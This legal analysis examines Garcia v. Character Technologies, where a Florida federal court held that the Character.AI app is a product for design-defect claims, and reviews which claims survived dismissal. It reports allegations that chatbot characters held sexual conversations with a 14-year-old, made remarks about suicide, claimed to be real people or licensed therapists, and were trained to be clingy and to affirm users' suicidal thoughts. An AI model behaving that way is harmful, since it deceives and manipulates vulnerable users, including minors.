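# Is an AI chatbot a product? Product liability in Garcia v. Character Technologies

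## The lawsuit and the law of defective products

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* is a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had spent months talking to AI chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, filed it in a Florida federal court in October 2024 against the company behind Character.AI, the app he used. Several of her claims rest on product liability, the law that holds makers and sellers liable for injuries caused by defective products. The company argued that its app was a service, which product liability does not cover, so the court had to decide whether an AI chatbot is a product.

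In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from the ideas or expressions within it. The allegations were still unproven at that point, and the parties settled before trial.

### The app, the parties and the allegations

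Character.AI let people message chatbots that played characters, including celebrities and fictional figures. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to generate language, produced the replies. Users could also make their own characters by entering a name, a description and a "definition", and could share them or keep them private. Users have made millions of characters, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Garcia alleged that even these relied mainly on the company's programming and training data, and less on the user's input. The app was free, but users could pay $9.99 a month for faster replies and exclusive content. Until August 2024, it was rated for ages 12 and over.

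Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character Technologies in 2021. Garcia sued the company, both founders and Google, which she accused of helping to build the app. She also sued Google's parent, Alphabet, but later dropped it from the case.

Her son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded the app in April 2023. According to Garcia he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his room and quit the junior varsity basketball team, and a therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. He talked mostly to characters modelled on the television series *Game of Thrones*, and some of those conversations were romantic or sexual. Sewell died by suicide on 28 February 2024, aged 14. (The court's order gives the year as 2025, a misprint; Garcia's original complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), has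 the correct date.)

Garcia objected to what the characters had said to Sewell about sex and suicide, and to how the company had built the app. Her complaints about the design were that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, and did not let users block indecent content. She also objected that the company had programmed the characters with human mannerisms, such as a stutter to convey nervousness or an ellipsis that made a chatbot appear to be typing. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the companies had set out to blur the line between human and machine, and that the platform had no means of alerting an adult when Sewell confided suicidal thoughts. No court has made findings on her account.

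Her lawyers turned these objections into two product claims. The first alleged a design defect, which is a flaw in a product's design that makes every unit unreasonably dangerous. The second alleged a failure to warn, meaning that the company did not tell users or parents of a danger and that a warning would have prevented the harm. She brought both claims in strict liability and in negligence, according to the legal blog Privacy World.

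### Strict liability and negligence

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant had a legal duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that the failure caused an injury. Much of the evidence is therefore about what the defendant did, what it knew, and what a careful company would have done in its place.

Strict liability is liability for harm from a defective product even if the maker took reasonable care. The Florida Supreme Court adopted it in 1976, in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor Co.* Justice Pariente (2015) quoted the requirements from *West* in a later decision of the same court, *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation*. The plaintiff must establish the manufacturer's relationship to the product, a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, and a causal link between that condition and the injury. In *West*, the court reasoned that makers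 should bear the cost of injuries because they put the products into trade, while the people who get hurt are ordinarily powerless to protect themselves.

If a treadmill's belt jumps to full speed whenever a runner presses two buttons at once, and a gym member falls and breaks her wrist as a result, she can sue the maker in strict liability because the treadmill is a product. She has to prove that the design was unreasonably dangerous and that it caused her fall, but she can win even if the maker tested the machine carefully. If she fell instead because a personal trainer told her to run too fast, she has to prove that the trainer was careless, because training is a service. She loses if the trainer did everything a careful trainer would do.

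Calling something a product does not by itself make anyone liable. Open Casebook, an online law textbook, notes that people can be injured by products that work exactly as they should, and a plaintiff who cannot show a defect has no claim, however bad the injury. A ruling that Character.AI was a service would not have ended Garcia's whole suit, since people can also sue over careless services, but it would have removed the claims that could succeed even if the company had been careful.

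### What counts as a product

Judge Conway had no Florida statutory definition of "product" to apply for this purpose. The law comes from court decisions, which draw on the Restatements of Torts. These are summaries of American injury law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, publishes about once a generation. A Restatement has no legal force until a court adopts it.

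In *West*, the Florida Supreme Court adopted section 402A of the 1965 Restatement (Second) of Torts. Section 402A makes sellers strictly liable for defective products but does not define "product". Its commentary gives examples, including a car, a water heater and a chair. Bexis (2023), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, adds that the commentary uses the words "chattels" and "articles", and that the standard legal dictionary treats a chattel as a physical object.

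Section 19(a) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, from 1998, defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as real estate and electricity, also count when their distribution and use are sufficiently like those of tangible goods.

Lawyers disagree about how much that second sentence covers. Bexis reads the Third Restatement as limiting products to physical things. Sanchez (2026), in a note for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, reads it as widening the older definition to include intangibles but not services. Sanchez's reading seems to fit the wording better, because section 19(a) includes electricity, which is intangible, and compares items by their distribution and use, whatever they are made of. But tangible goods are still the starting point, and anyone who wants to include something else has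 to argue by analogy to them.

Courts have often found that software does not fit that analogy. The law firm Reed Smith, in *Courts Redefining Software as Product Generates New Risks*, gives the usual reasons: software is intangible, companies often license it instead of selling it, and its failures tend to look like bad service or a broken contract. The American Law Institute describes a case in the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, in which the plaintiff sued under New Jersey's product liability statute over a tool that scored the risk of releasing defendants before trial. The court used the section 19(a) definition, which both sides accepted, and held that the tool was not a product because it was a formula and was not distributed commercially. The second reason would not help the maker of an app with paying subscribers.

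Courts have also rejected claims from people injured by inaccurate information in books, software and GPS devices, on the ground that information is not a product, according to a law review note by Reutiman. Reutiman thinks the tangibility test is no longer useful and wants courts to drop it. Both lines of cases are obstacles to treating a chatbot as a product, since it is software and its output is words.

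When section 402A does not settle a question, Florida's courts look to the purpose of strict liability and to decisions in other states before extending it. They did so in *West*, which let injured bystanders sue as well as buyers and users, and in a 1994 decision that extended strict liability to companies that lease out defective goods. Judge Conway followed that approach with Character.AI.

### When a design is defective

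If the app is a product, a plaintiff must next show that its design was defective. American courts use two main tests for this.

Under the consumer expectations test, which comes from the Second Restatement, a design is defective if the product turns out to be less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, provided that the person was using it as intended or in some other way the maker could foresee. The standard is objective, so it does not depend on what one particular customer expected. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The Third Restatement has a stricter version, in which the plaintiff must normally prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the harm and that omitting it made the product not reasonably safe.

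The issue in *Aubin* was which of these tests Florida follows. William Aubin supervised building work in the early 1970s and breathed in dust containing Union Carbide's asbestos. Decades later he developed mesothelioma, an incurable cancer. A jury found for him, but an intermediate appeals court reversed, holding among other things that the trial judge should have used the Third Restatement's test. The Florida Supreme Court reinstated the judgment of about $6.6 million and kept the consumer expectations test.

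Justice Pariente's opinion gives several reasons for not requiring the plaintiff to prove that a safer alternative design existed. Such a requirement brings negligence back into strict liability, and places a heavier burden on an injured person than negligence would. It could also shield a novel product from liability altogether if no alternative exists yet. And manufacturers shape what buyers expect through their marketing, so it is fair to hold them to those expectations. The plaintiff may still offer evidence of a safer design, and the defendant may answer that no such design existed or that the benefits outweighed the risks.

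The main difficulty with the consumer expectations test is that ordinary people may not know how safely a complicated product should perform. In *Cavanaugh v. Stryker Corporation* (2020), which concerned a surgical suction device that patients never buy and rarely hear of, Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal held that the jury should use the risk-utility test alone. The court added that a product's complexity is not enough by itself to rule out the consumer expectations test. It read *Aubin* as letting plaintiffs choose that test wherever an ordinary consumer could form expectations about the product.

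Judge Brasher (2023), writing in *Cates v. Zeltiq Aesthetics, Inc* for the federal appeals court that covers Florida, described the consumer expectations test as the state's default. The Supreme Court of Florida (2020), in *In Re: Standard Jury Instructions in Civil Cases*, authorised model instructions that offer this test and the risk-utility test as alternatives, so a plaintiff may prove a defect by weighing risks against benefits but doesn't have to. A state statute also requires the jury to judge a design by the scientific and technical knowledge of the time when the maker produced it, which could matter a good deal for chatbots because they change so fast.

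Judge Conway applied neither test because the case had not reached that stage. Garcia's original complaint included allegations relevant to both. She alleged that the defendants marketed the characters as "AIs that feel alive" and presented the app as suitable for children, which bears on what a consumer would expect of it. She also alleged that safer designs were feasible at negligible extra cost. Character.AI was distributed directly to the public through app stores, so it looks much more like the products in *Aubin* than the suction device in *Cavanaugh*. It is less clear whether the "ordinary consumer" of such an app would be a 14-year-old or a parent, and the order does not address that question.

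### What a judge can decide on a motion to dismiss

The May 2025 ruling came on a motion to dismiss, a defendant's request to end a claim at the start. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and decides whether those facts support a plausible claim that the defendant is liable. The judge does not accept a legal conclusion as true just because the plaintiff labels it a fact. Garcia therefore had to describe features of the app that could amount to defects, rather than merely call it a defective product.

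A judge can dismiss a claim that would fail even if everything the plaintiff alleges were true, and Judge Conway dismissed one of Garcia's claims on that basis. She could also decide whether an app like the one described in the complaint can be a product under Florida law. But she could not find that Character.AI had the defects Garcia alleged, that they caused Sewell's death, or that the company had been careless, because those findings require evidence.

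*Cates* illustrates how much harder the later stages are. Terrance Cates sued the maker of a fat-freezing device after the treated tissue grew instead of shrinking. His claims ended at summary judgment, where a judge reviews each side's evidence and decides whether a jury has anything to resolve. Nobody disputed that the device was a product or that Cates had the condition. He lost on design defect because he could point only to a known, rare side effect and had no evidence of a flaw in the design. The appeals court said he would lose under either test.

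## Why the court treated the Character.AI app as a product

Unlike the device maker in *Cates*, the defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* disputed that there was a product at all. They argued that the app is a service. Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dealt with that argument in under five pages of the May 2025 order.

Garcia accused the defendants of taking an "all or nothing" approach. She replied that the app might have some aspects of a service, but it also had many aspects of a product.

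Henson observes in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* (2026) that Judge Conway looked at the app's expressive characteristics instead of deciding how much of the app is a service. These are different questions, since running an online bank account is a service even though the account expresses very little. The order therefore leaves the defendants' actual argument mostly unanswered, and a defendant in a later case could fairly raise it again.

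### Words and ideas are not products

Judge Conway began with the rule that courts generally do not treat ideas, images, information or words as products, citing three cases about games and other media. In *James v. Meow Media*, parents sued the companies behind violent games and films used by a 14-year-old who had shot and killed classmates. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the communicative content of the cartridges, cassettes and internet transmissions was not a product. In *Wilson v. Midway Games*, a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and a Connecticut federal court held that the game was not a product because the harm came from its expressive ideas. In *Watters v. TSR*, the Sixth Circuit refused to extend strict liability to the words and pictures in the literature for Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy role-playing game.

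Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers explained the reasoning in *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction/Personal Injury Products Liability Litigation*, a 2023 ruling from the US District Court for the Northern District of California that Judge Conway also cited. Her example was *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which mushroom enthusiasts became severely ill after relying on a reference book to identify safe wild mushrooms. The appeals court in that case said that a volume of Shakespeare's sonnets consists of material and print, which may be a product, and ideas, which may not. A reader who cut her hand on a badly made binding could therefore sue over a defective product, but the mushroom enthusiasts could not because the book's ideas had caused their harm.

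An app has no paper or print, so a court applying the rule from *Winter* to software has to identify some part of the app that corresponds to them. Courts disagree about whether any part does.

### Social media, Lyft and Grindr

Judge Conway used two rulings on social media to show the disagreement. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023), a California state trial court found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product" because it connects its users. The court did not consider whether the newsfeed or the recommendation algorithm might be a product by itself. In the other ruling, Judge Gonzalez Rogers found *Jacobs* and similar rulings on Airbnb, Snapchat and an online game unpersuasive because the courts had barely explained why they called these things services.

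Her own case combined hundreds of suits on behalf of children against the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. She rejected the sweeping arguments of both sides. The plaintiffs argued that the apps were tangible because they make phones vibrate, and she answered that the vibration comes from the phone. They also compared downloading an app to buying a container from a shop, but she could not see what the comparison was meant to show. Nor did she accept that the platforms were purely services. She considered each alleged defect separately, asking whether it resembled a feature of a physical object and whether the complaint depended on content. She allowed product claims over weak age checks and parental controls, which she compared to the child locks on medicine bottles and televisions, and over missing screen-time limits, which she compared to timers and alarms.

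Judge Conway cited the outcome of that ruling but did not use its method. In her product analysis, she never compared a feature of Character.AI with a physical object. The wording of her holding comes from a more local source.

In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a driver for the ride-hailing company had struck Theresa Brookes in a pedestrian crossing. She claimed that the app was defective because it got drivers into the habit of checking it constantly, according to *Landmark Order Issued in Lyft Litigation*, an account by her law firm, RDCY. Judge Jamie Goodman held that the app was a product under Florida law because her claims arose from a defect in the app, not from the ideas or expressions in it. Judge Conway repeated that contrast almost word for word in her *Garcia* holding.

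The other Florida authority was *T.V. v. Grindr, LLC* (2024), a case in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida about a minor who used a dating app for gay men, met adults through it and later killed himself. A magistrate judge reasoned that Grindr had designed, marketed and profited from the app. The family sued over choices such as omitting age detection tools and showing the nearest users first, not over what users said to each other.

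Neither *Brookes* nor the *Grindr* recommendation is strong authority. *Brookes* is the decision of a single state trial judge in Palm Beach County, which other courts can ignore. Judge Gonzalez Rogers mistakenly described it as an appellate ruling. Its advantage is that Judge Goodman ruled at summary judgment, with evidence in front of him. The *Grindr* document is only a magistrate judge's recommendation. Grindr objected to it, and the parties agreed to dismiss the case before the district judge had adopted it, as Judge Conway acknowledged in a footnote. In a note that would have helped Character Technologies, the magistrate judge also saw no sign that Florida would depart from the unanimous decisions refusing to treat services as products. Judge Conway cited no Florida appellate decision on whether an app is a product.

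### What the court held

Judge Conway concluded that Character.AI "is a product for the purposes of Plaintiff's product liability claims", but only "so far as" those claims concern flaws in the app itself. Claims based on "ideas or expressions within the app" fall outside the ruling.

Law firms have described the ruling to their clients quite differently. The judge ruled on one app, under one state's law, and only for some of the complaints about it, so Morrison Foerster's announcement that software had gained "new status as a product" is too broad. The firm also misquotes the holding by adding the word "strict" before "products liability claims", although Garcia's product claims rested on negligence as well.

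Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) reads the order the opposite way, saying that whether the chatbot was a product "remained open". This is hard to reconcile with the text, because Judge Conway wrote "is a product", not that Garcia had plausibly alleged one. A few pages earlier, she had expressly left a free speech question open, but she did not do so here. Garcia still had to prove that her injuries came from the design, and a trial judge can revise a ruling like this before final judgment. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* comes closest to the order in saying that the app is a product so long as the defect arises from its design.

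### Sorting Garcia's allegations

Because of the "so far as" limit, a lot depends on which complaints count as design. Judge Conway sorted them in a few sentences without giving a test. Under Judge Gonzalez Rogers's approach, the test is whether a complaint is "content-agnostic", meaning it would still stand if the characters had said something else. The last column below applies that test to Judge Conway's list.

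| Garcia's complaint | Judge Conway's category | Would it stand if the characters had said something else? |
|---|---|---|
| The app did not confirm users' ages | Design | Yes |
| The app had no reporting mechanism | Design | Yes |
| Users could not exclude indecent content | Design | Arguably |
| Characters had human mannerisms | Design | Only in part |
| Characters had sexual conversations with Sewell | Content | No |
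| Characters made remarks about suicide | Content | No |

A complaint about a missing filter can be about the app's design, even though a filter matters only because there is content to filter out. Similarly, a lock on a television is part of the television, whatever is on. Social media companies made a similar argument that complaints about parental controls were really about content, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected it.

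Judge Conway counted the characters' mannerisms as design, although some of them are part of what the chatbot says. The ellipsis that made a character appear to be typing is part of the app's interface, but the stutters and fillers such as "Uhm" and "Heh" are text in the replies themselves.

### "Only possible because of" the design

Judge Conway accepted that the conversations may have been what ultimately harmed Sewell, but wrote that "these harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Without that reasoning, the design flaws Garcia alleged would not have been connected to the injury.

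The statement is doubtful if taken literally. The app was rated for ages 12 and over and Sewell was 14, so an age check would have kept him out only if the company had also raised the minimum age. A reporting button does not stop a conversation that the user wants to continue. A filter for indecent content could have blocked the sexual messages, but probably not his last exchange with the character he was attached to, which was affectionate and not explicit. He could also have had the same conversations with a character that never stuttered, though he might have cared about it less. But on a motion to dismiss, Garcia needed to show only a plausible causal link between these features and the harm, not that the harm was impossible without them. The features together supply that link.

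A bigger problem is that the same reasoning would apply to almost anything online, because every harmful message reaches its reader through an app that somebody designed. In an earlier case, the plaintiffs said that Netflix had recommended a show involving suicide to a girl who then killed herself. Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed their claims because "[w]ithout the content" they would have no claim. Character Technologies could make the same argument, since an app with no age checks but only harmless conversations would not have hurt anyone. *Brookes*, which Judge Conway used to decide *Garcia*, is a much clearer example of a design claim, because the danger there was that drivers kept looking at the screen, whatever was on it.

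### Whether content comes in through design

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor who blogs about internet law, calls the line between defects in an app and the expression within it "illusory". He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He adds that design is part of the developer's own expression, and that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks when the First Amendment forbids the government to require them. That last point became weaker in June 2025, when the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. The ruling means at least some such requirements are constitutional, though the case did not concern chatbots.

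Some judges share Goldman's doubts. Henson describes *Patterson v. Meta Platforms* (2025), in which plaintiffs alleged that social media algorithms had radicalised an 18-year-old who later committed a mass shooting. A New York appeals court dismissed the claims because it could not separate them from the extremist material the shooter had seen. It relied mainly on Section 230, a federal statute that generally stops courts from treating online platforms as the publishers of what their users post. Two justices dissented because they saw autoplay, infinite scroll and poor parental controls as features of a standardised product. Goldman's *Section 230 Defeats Underage User's Lawsuit Against Grindr* reports that the statute also defeated *Doll v. Pelphrey*, a suit that presented Grindr's lack of age checks as a design defect. These cases apply only partly to Character.AI, because its own model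 generated the replies that Garcia complained about.

Jane Bambauer, a law professor who works on free speech and injury law, argues in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* that the order's product analysis is correct. She says that by confining the claims to things like age checks and content controls, Judge Conway avoided the First Amendment defences that media companies normally raise against design claims. Goldman argues that design is expression, but the court in the District of Columbia's suit over Meta's addictive features noted that Meta had not identified even a vague message that those features convey. In *Five Decisions Illustrate How Section 230 Is Fading Fast*, Goldman objects that every algorithm encodes its provider's preferences. That's true, but a preference is not necessarily a message, and it is hard to say what a missing age check communicates.

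This answer works less well for a model whose maker trained it to sound affectionate. *Chatbot Output Can Reflect Human Expression* (2025), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explains how developers influence what a chatbot says. During training, people give positive feedback to the kinds of reply the company wants and negative feedback to others. The company also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions for the model.

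A company might tell its raters to reward warmth and to mark down any reply that lets a conversation end, and its characters might then say they miss users and ask them to stay. The company's choice looks like a design defect because it was made before anyone opened the app, it affects every user, and the company could have chosen differently. But the defect appears only in words, and the company can fix it only by changing what the characters say. Arnold & Porter describes existing suits of this kind, which allege that companies trained chatbots to affirm whatever users say and that validating suicidal thoughts was a foreseeable result.

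The argument for treating a chatbot's behavior as design is that the maker chooses how its model behaves and should be responsible for that, as a carmaker is for a car's steering. This argument is stronger here than it would be against Facebook, where users write the posts. But a novelist also chooses how her characters behave, and nobody can sue over a novel as a defective product. EFF uses the same facts to argue that chatbot output often reflects human expression and deserves protection. Companies that defend the output as speech by saying their employees chose the model's manner therefore strengthen the case that they designed it, but denying that choice would weaken their speech claim.

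One approach is to separate claims about a general tendency from claims about a particular message. A claim that training made the characters clingy with everyone does not depend on any one sentence, unlike a claim that a specific reply encouraged a suicide. Judge Conway's treatment of the mannerisms suggests that she would have let the claim about training proceed. But a plaintiff would still have to prove the tendency by showing the jury the replies.

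### Whether the chatbot's output is speech

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive the characters' speech. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but said the defendants had not explained why words strung together by an LLM are speech. They had compared the characters to those in video games and to people on social media without showing that the output was expressive in the same way. She cited Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where Barrett asked whether a platform's owners make an expressive choice when they leave an AI tool to decide which posts are hateful. Character.AI's output seemed closer to that situation, so Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, though she did not hold that it isn't. She later declined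 to send the question to an appeals court, according to EFF.

In *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Clay Calvert objects that Justice Barrett was discussing decisions about other people's posts, whereas this case is about new words. He thinks those words are plainly speech under the Supreme Court's video game ruling, which protected games because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters and dialogue. Bambauer adds that Judge Conway contradicts herself, since her product holding refers to "expressions within the app" soon after she declined to call the output speech. Strictly speaking, both rulings can stand. Product law excludes the advice in a mushroom guide whether or not the Constitution protects it, so she could apply that rule without settling the constitutional question. But the critics are probably right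 that the output is speech. *Wilson* and the *Watters* litigation are among the cases she cited for leaving words and ideas out of product law, and she also cited them in her First Amendment discussion as examples of courts protecting games.

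## Which claims survived, which was dismissed, and how the case ended

After refusing to dismiss the whole case on First Amendment grounds or to treat the app purely as a service, Judge Conway considered the defendants' objections to individual claims. She dismissed only one claim in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). Google and the founders also objected that Garcia had lumped the defendants together. The judge called Garcia's complaint "not a model of clarity" but thought it gave each defendant fair notice.

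Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* lists the claims in the amended complaint of November 2024, including wrongful death, survivorship (claims Sewell could have brought had he lived) and loss of filial consortium (a parent's loss of a child's companionship). Judge Conway did not discuss those three separately.

| Claim | Defendants' objection | Result | Judge Conway's reason |
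|---|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The app is a service | Survived, with a limit | The app is a product so far as the claims concern defects in it |
| Failure to warn | Garcia did not allege that she monitored Sewell's technology use or read warnings | Survived | She alleged that she would have kept him off the app had she known the dangers |
| Negligence | The defendants had no special relationship with Sewell, so no duty | Survived | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control |
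| Negligence per se | Garcia alleged no simulated sexual activity | Survived | Both sides offered only bare assertions |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | No deception harmed Sewell | Survived | Garcia alleged that he believed the characters were real |
| Unjust enrichment | Sewell got premium features in return, and Google got nothing directly from him | Survived | The exchange may have been inadequate, and Google may have received his data |
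| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The conduct was not outrageous and not aimed at Garcia | Dismissed without leave to amend | There was no physical contact, and Garcia was neither the target nor present |
| Wrongful death, survivorship, loss of filial consortium | No separate objection discussed | Survived | No separate reason |
| Google's liability as a component part manufacturer | The app contained no proprietary Google part | Survived | Google allegedly contributed technology and helped to integrate it |
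| Google's liability for aiding and abetting | Google neither knew of wrongdoing nor gave substantial help | Survived | Google allegedly knew the risks and supplied tailored cloud services |

### The duty to take care

In Florida, a defendant is not liable for another person's suicide unless it owed that person a legal duty. A defendant can assume this duty by taking custody of someone, as a hospital does when it admits a patient whom its staff can watch and restrain. The defendants said they had no such relationship with Sewell. Garcia conceded that they never had physical custody of him, and relied instead on the company's control over an app that she said targeted minors. Judge Conway did not accept this argument because Garcia cited no authority for it.

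She found a duty on a different basis. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), a case about a worker whose trenching machine hit a buried power cable, the Florida Supreme Court said that a duty arises "whenever a human endeavor creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". The defendant must also be in a position to control the risk. Garcia had repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew the app was risky and released it anyway. If so, they had to reduce the risk or make sure there were sufficient precautions against it.

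The order does not explain how these two rules fit together. If creating a foreseeable risk is enough, it is unclear why anyone suing over a suicide would need to show custody. Most likely, custody matters when a defendant merely failed to prevent a suicide, whereas *McCain* applies to a defendant who helped create the danger. Garcia accused the defendants of creating the danger, but they could have disputed that at trial.

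The risk that Garcia said the defendants knew about was also rather general. The main warning the order describes was not about suicide; it came from Google employees who feared that people would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The claim survived because *McCain* requires only a general threat of harm for a duty to exist. Garcia would still have had to prove that the defendants' carelessness caused this particular death.

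None of this reasoning depends on the app being a product. Suppose a company hired actors to play the same characters by text message and let 14-year-olds sign up. That would be a service, but the company would still have created a risk it could control, and it would owe the same duty. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), in an article for lawyers, say the duty arose because the defendants knew the risks of "their product" and released it anyway. That wording makes the two rulings look more connected than they are.

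### The other surviving claims

On failure to warn, the founders' side argued that Garcia had not alleged that she habitually monitored Sewell's technology use, used parental restrictions or read software warnings. A plaintiff who ignored a warning label cannot claim that its inadequacy caused her injury, nor can someone who already knew the danger. But Judge Conway knew of no authority that requires a plaintiff to allege a history of heeding warnings. Goldman asks whether Garcia would have seen a warning in an app that only her son used. A company can address warnings to parents, such as on the app store page, but Garcia would have had to show that one would have reached her.

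Negligence per se means that breaking certain safety statutes counts as negligence in itself. Garcia relied on a Florida criminal statute against intentionally simulating sexual activity live online when the person responsible knows, or should know, that a child under 16 is watching. She quoted messages in which a character described kissing Sewell and moaning. Neither side properly argued whether text like this simulates sexual activity, so the judge let the claim continue. Goldman doubts that the defendants had the intent the statute requires. This was probably the weakest surviving claim, since the main reason it survived was that the defendants had not argued their objection well enough.

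The claim under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act concerned characters that insisted they were real people and others that claimed to be licensed therapists. (McWaters and Stubblefield appear to mean this claim when they refer to "a state product liability statute", but the act is a consumer protection law.) Judge Conway noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that Sewell believed the therapists were licensed, but Garcia's allegation that he believed the characters were real was enough. Goldman objects that a character's statements about itself are part of the entertainment, not marketing. That may be right about a character who claims to be a queen, but a company that charges for a chatbot that denies being one is arguably misleading people about what they are paying for.

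The deception and negligence per se claims depend heavily on what the characters said. The judge's exclusion of "ideas or expressions" applied only to the product claims, so the defendants would have had to rely on the First Amendment for protection against the deception and negligence per se claims.

Unjust enrichment is a claim to recover a benefit that it would be unfair for the defendant to keep. Garcia said the defendants had taken Sewell's subscription fees and large amounts of his personal data. Character Technologies answered that Sewell got premium features in exchange. Judge Conway was not ready to say that those features were adequate payment, or that the user agreement covered the data. Goldman points out that courts do not normally ask whether each side of a contract got a fair price, and warns that the theory would threaten almost every business that keeps customer data. His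 first point is weaker than it looks, because Garcia had disowned any contract that Sewell made as a minor, and the Florida case law the judge cited does ask whether the payment was "adequate". His second point is a serious objection. Garcia could not base her claim against Google on its access to models trained on user data, because that benefit was too indirect, but she could base it on her allegation that Google had access to Sewell's data itself.

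### Why the emotional distress claim failed

Intentional infliction of emotional distress (IIED) is a claim that outrageous conduct, intentional or reckless, caused the plaintiff severe distress. In a 2014 case, Judge Conway had written that conduct outrageous enough to support such a claim "typically requires offensive physical contact". The federal appeals court that covers Florida had also held that sexually explicit comments and invitations to have sex are not enough under Florida law. Because all of Sewell's interactions with the characters took place through his phone or other devices, Judge Conway found that the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough.

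The judge added that the claim would fail even if the conduct were outrageous. The defendant must have directed the conduct at the plaintiff, or at her child while she was present. The judge cited a case in which parents who discovered that someone had sexually abused their daughter could not recover for their own distress because they had not been present. By her own account, Garcia did not know about the nature of the app until after Sewell died.

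The judge dismissed this claim because Garcia had been absent during the conversations, which would have been a problem even if Sewell had survived. Futurism attributed the dismissal to his death, but that reason is not in the order. The dismissal was without leave to amend, so Garcia could not rewrite the claim and refile it.

Goldman questions why the judge treated Garcia separately from her son when she was also suing on behalf of his estate. Garcia's absence does not defeat a claim for distress that Sewell himself suffered, so the dismissal of any such claim must rest on the lack of physical contact. That would be a very broad rule for chatbots, since software cannot touch anyone. The word "typically" allows for some exceptions, but the judge does not say in the order what they might be.

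### Google as a supplier of parts

Google did not distribute Character.AI, so Garcia needed another basis for holding it liable. One option was to treat Google as a component part manufacturer, a company that supplies part of a finished product. In Florida, such a company is liable if its part was itself defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

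Google said that none of its proprietary technology was in the app. Judge Conway agreed that Garcia would have no case if she meant only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA, a chatbot model the founders had worked on at Google, because Google had made that technology public. She compared this to an earlier case in which a company did not become a supplier when a generic drugmaker copied its label. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI, and had provided cloud computing without which the app "wouldn't be a product". The alleged defect was that the model was human-like.

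The cloud computing allegation is a weak basis for saying that Google helped to integrate a model into the app. Renting out processors is different from deciding how an app will use a model, and according to the order, the cloud partnership began in May 2023, a month after Sewell started using Character.AI. In a sworn statement from August 2025, which Garcia attached to her Senate testimony, Shazeer said that Character Technologies got most of its computing power from Microsoft and Oracle until March 2023. He also said that the company's model drew on research he had published at Google but contained no Google trade secrets, proprietary code or proprietary data. As a defendant, Shazeer had an obvious interest in saying this, and no court ruled on whether he was right. If he was, this part of the case against Google would have been at risk of failing.

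Goldman worries that the court's reasoning could make any company that lets others build apps on its large language model strictly liable for any harm those apps cause. He thinks model makers would respond by offering only their own apps, so even fewer companies would control the industry.

The integration rule is narrower than that. Judge Conway contrasted Google with a company whose work designing car seats with the carmaker Saturn did not count as substantial participation. A company that sells access to a standard model and has no say in the customer's app seems even less involved than the seat designer. Goldman's concern is stronger where the part itself is defective, because the supplier can then be liable without having participated in the integration. If a human-like manner is a defect in the model, and not just in the way one app uses it, the model's developer could be liable for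 many different apps.

### Google's alleged help and knowledge

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies. She had to allege that Character Technologies had committed a wrong, that Google actually knew about it, and that Google gave substantial help. Google argued that nobody can aid and abet strict liability, because a maker can be strictly liable without knowing about the defect. Judge Conway replied in a footnote that a plaintiff can still prove the helper knew.

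On knowledge, she relied on Garcia's allegations that Google employees had researched the dangers of its AI models and that internal reports had revealed defects in LaMDA. She compared this to a case in which a bank's own investigator had looked into a fraudster's accounts. The comparison is imperfect because the bank had investigated the wrongdoer, while Google's employees had studied an earlier Google model. Goldman adds that Google or Character Technologies may have fixed the problems after 2021, and that the judge could not consider evidence of this on a motion to dismiss.

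Google's alleged help was again its cloud computing services. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for helping terrorists who used their platforms in the same way as other users. Judge Conway distinguished that case because, according to Garcia, Google offered its services only to sophisticated customers and tailored them to Character Technologies' needs. Treating these services as help makes more sense than treating them as evidence that Google helped design the app, since someone can help with a wrong without designing anything.

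### Alphabet and the founders

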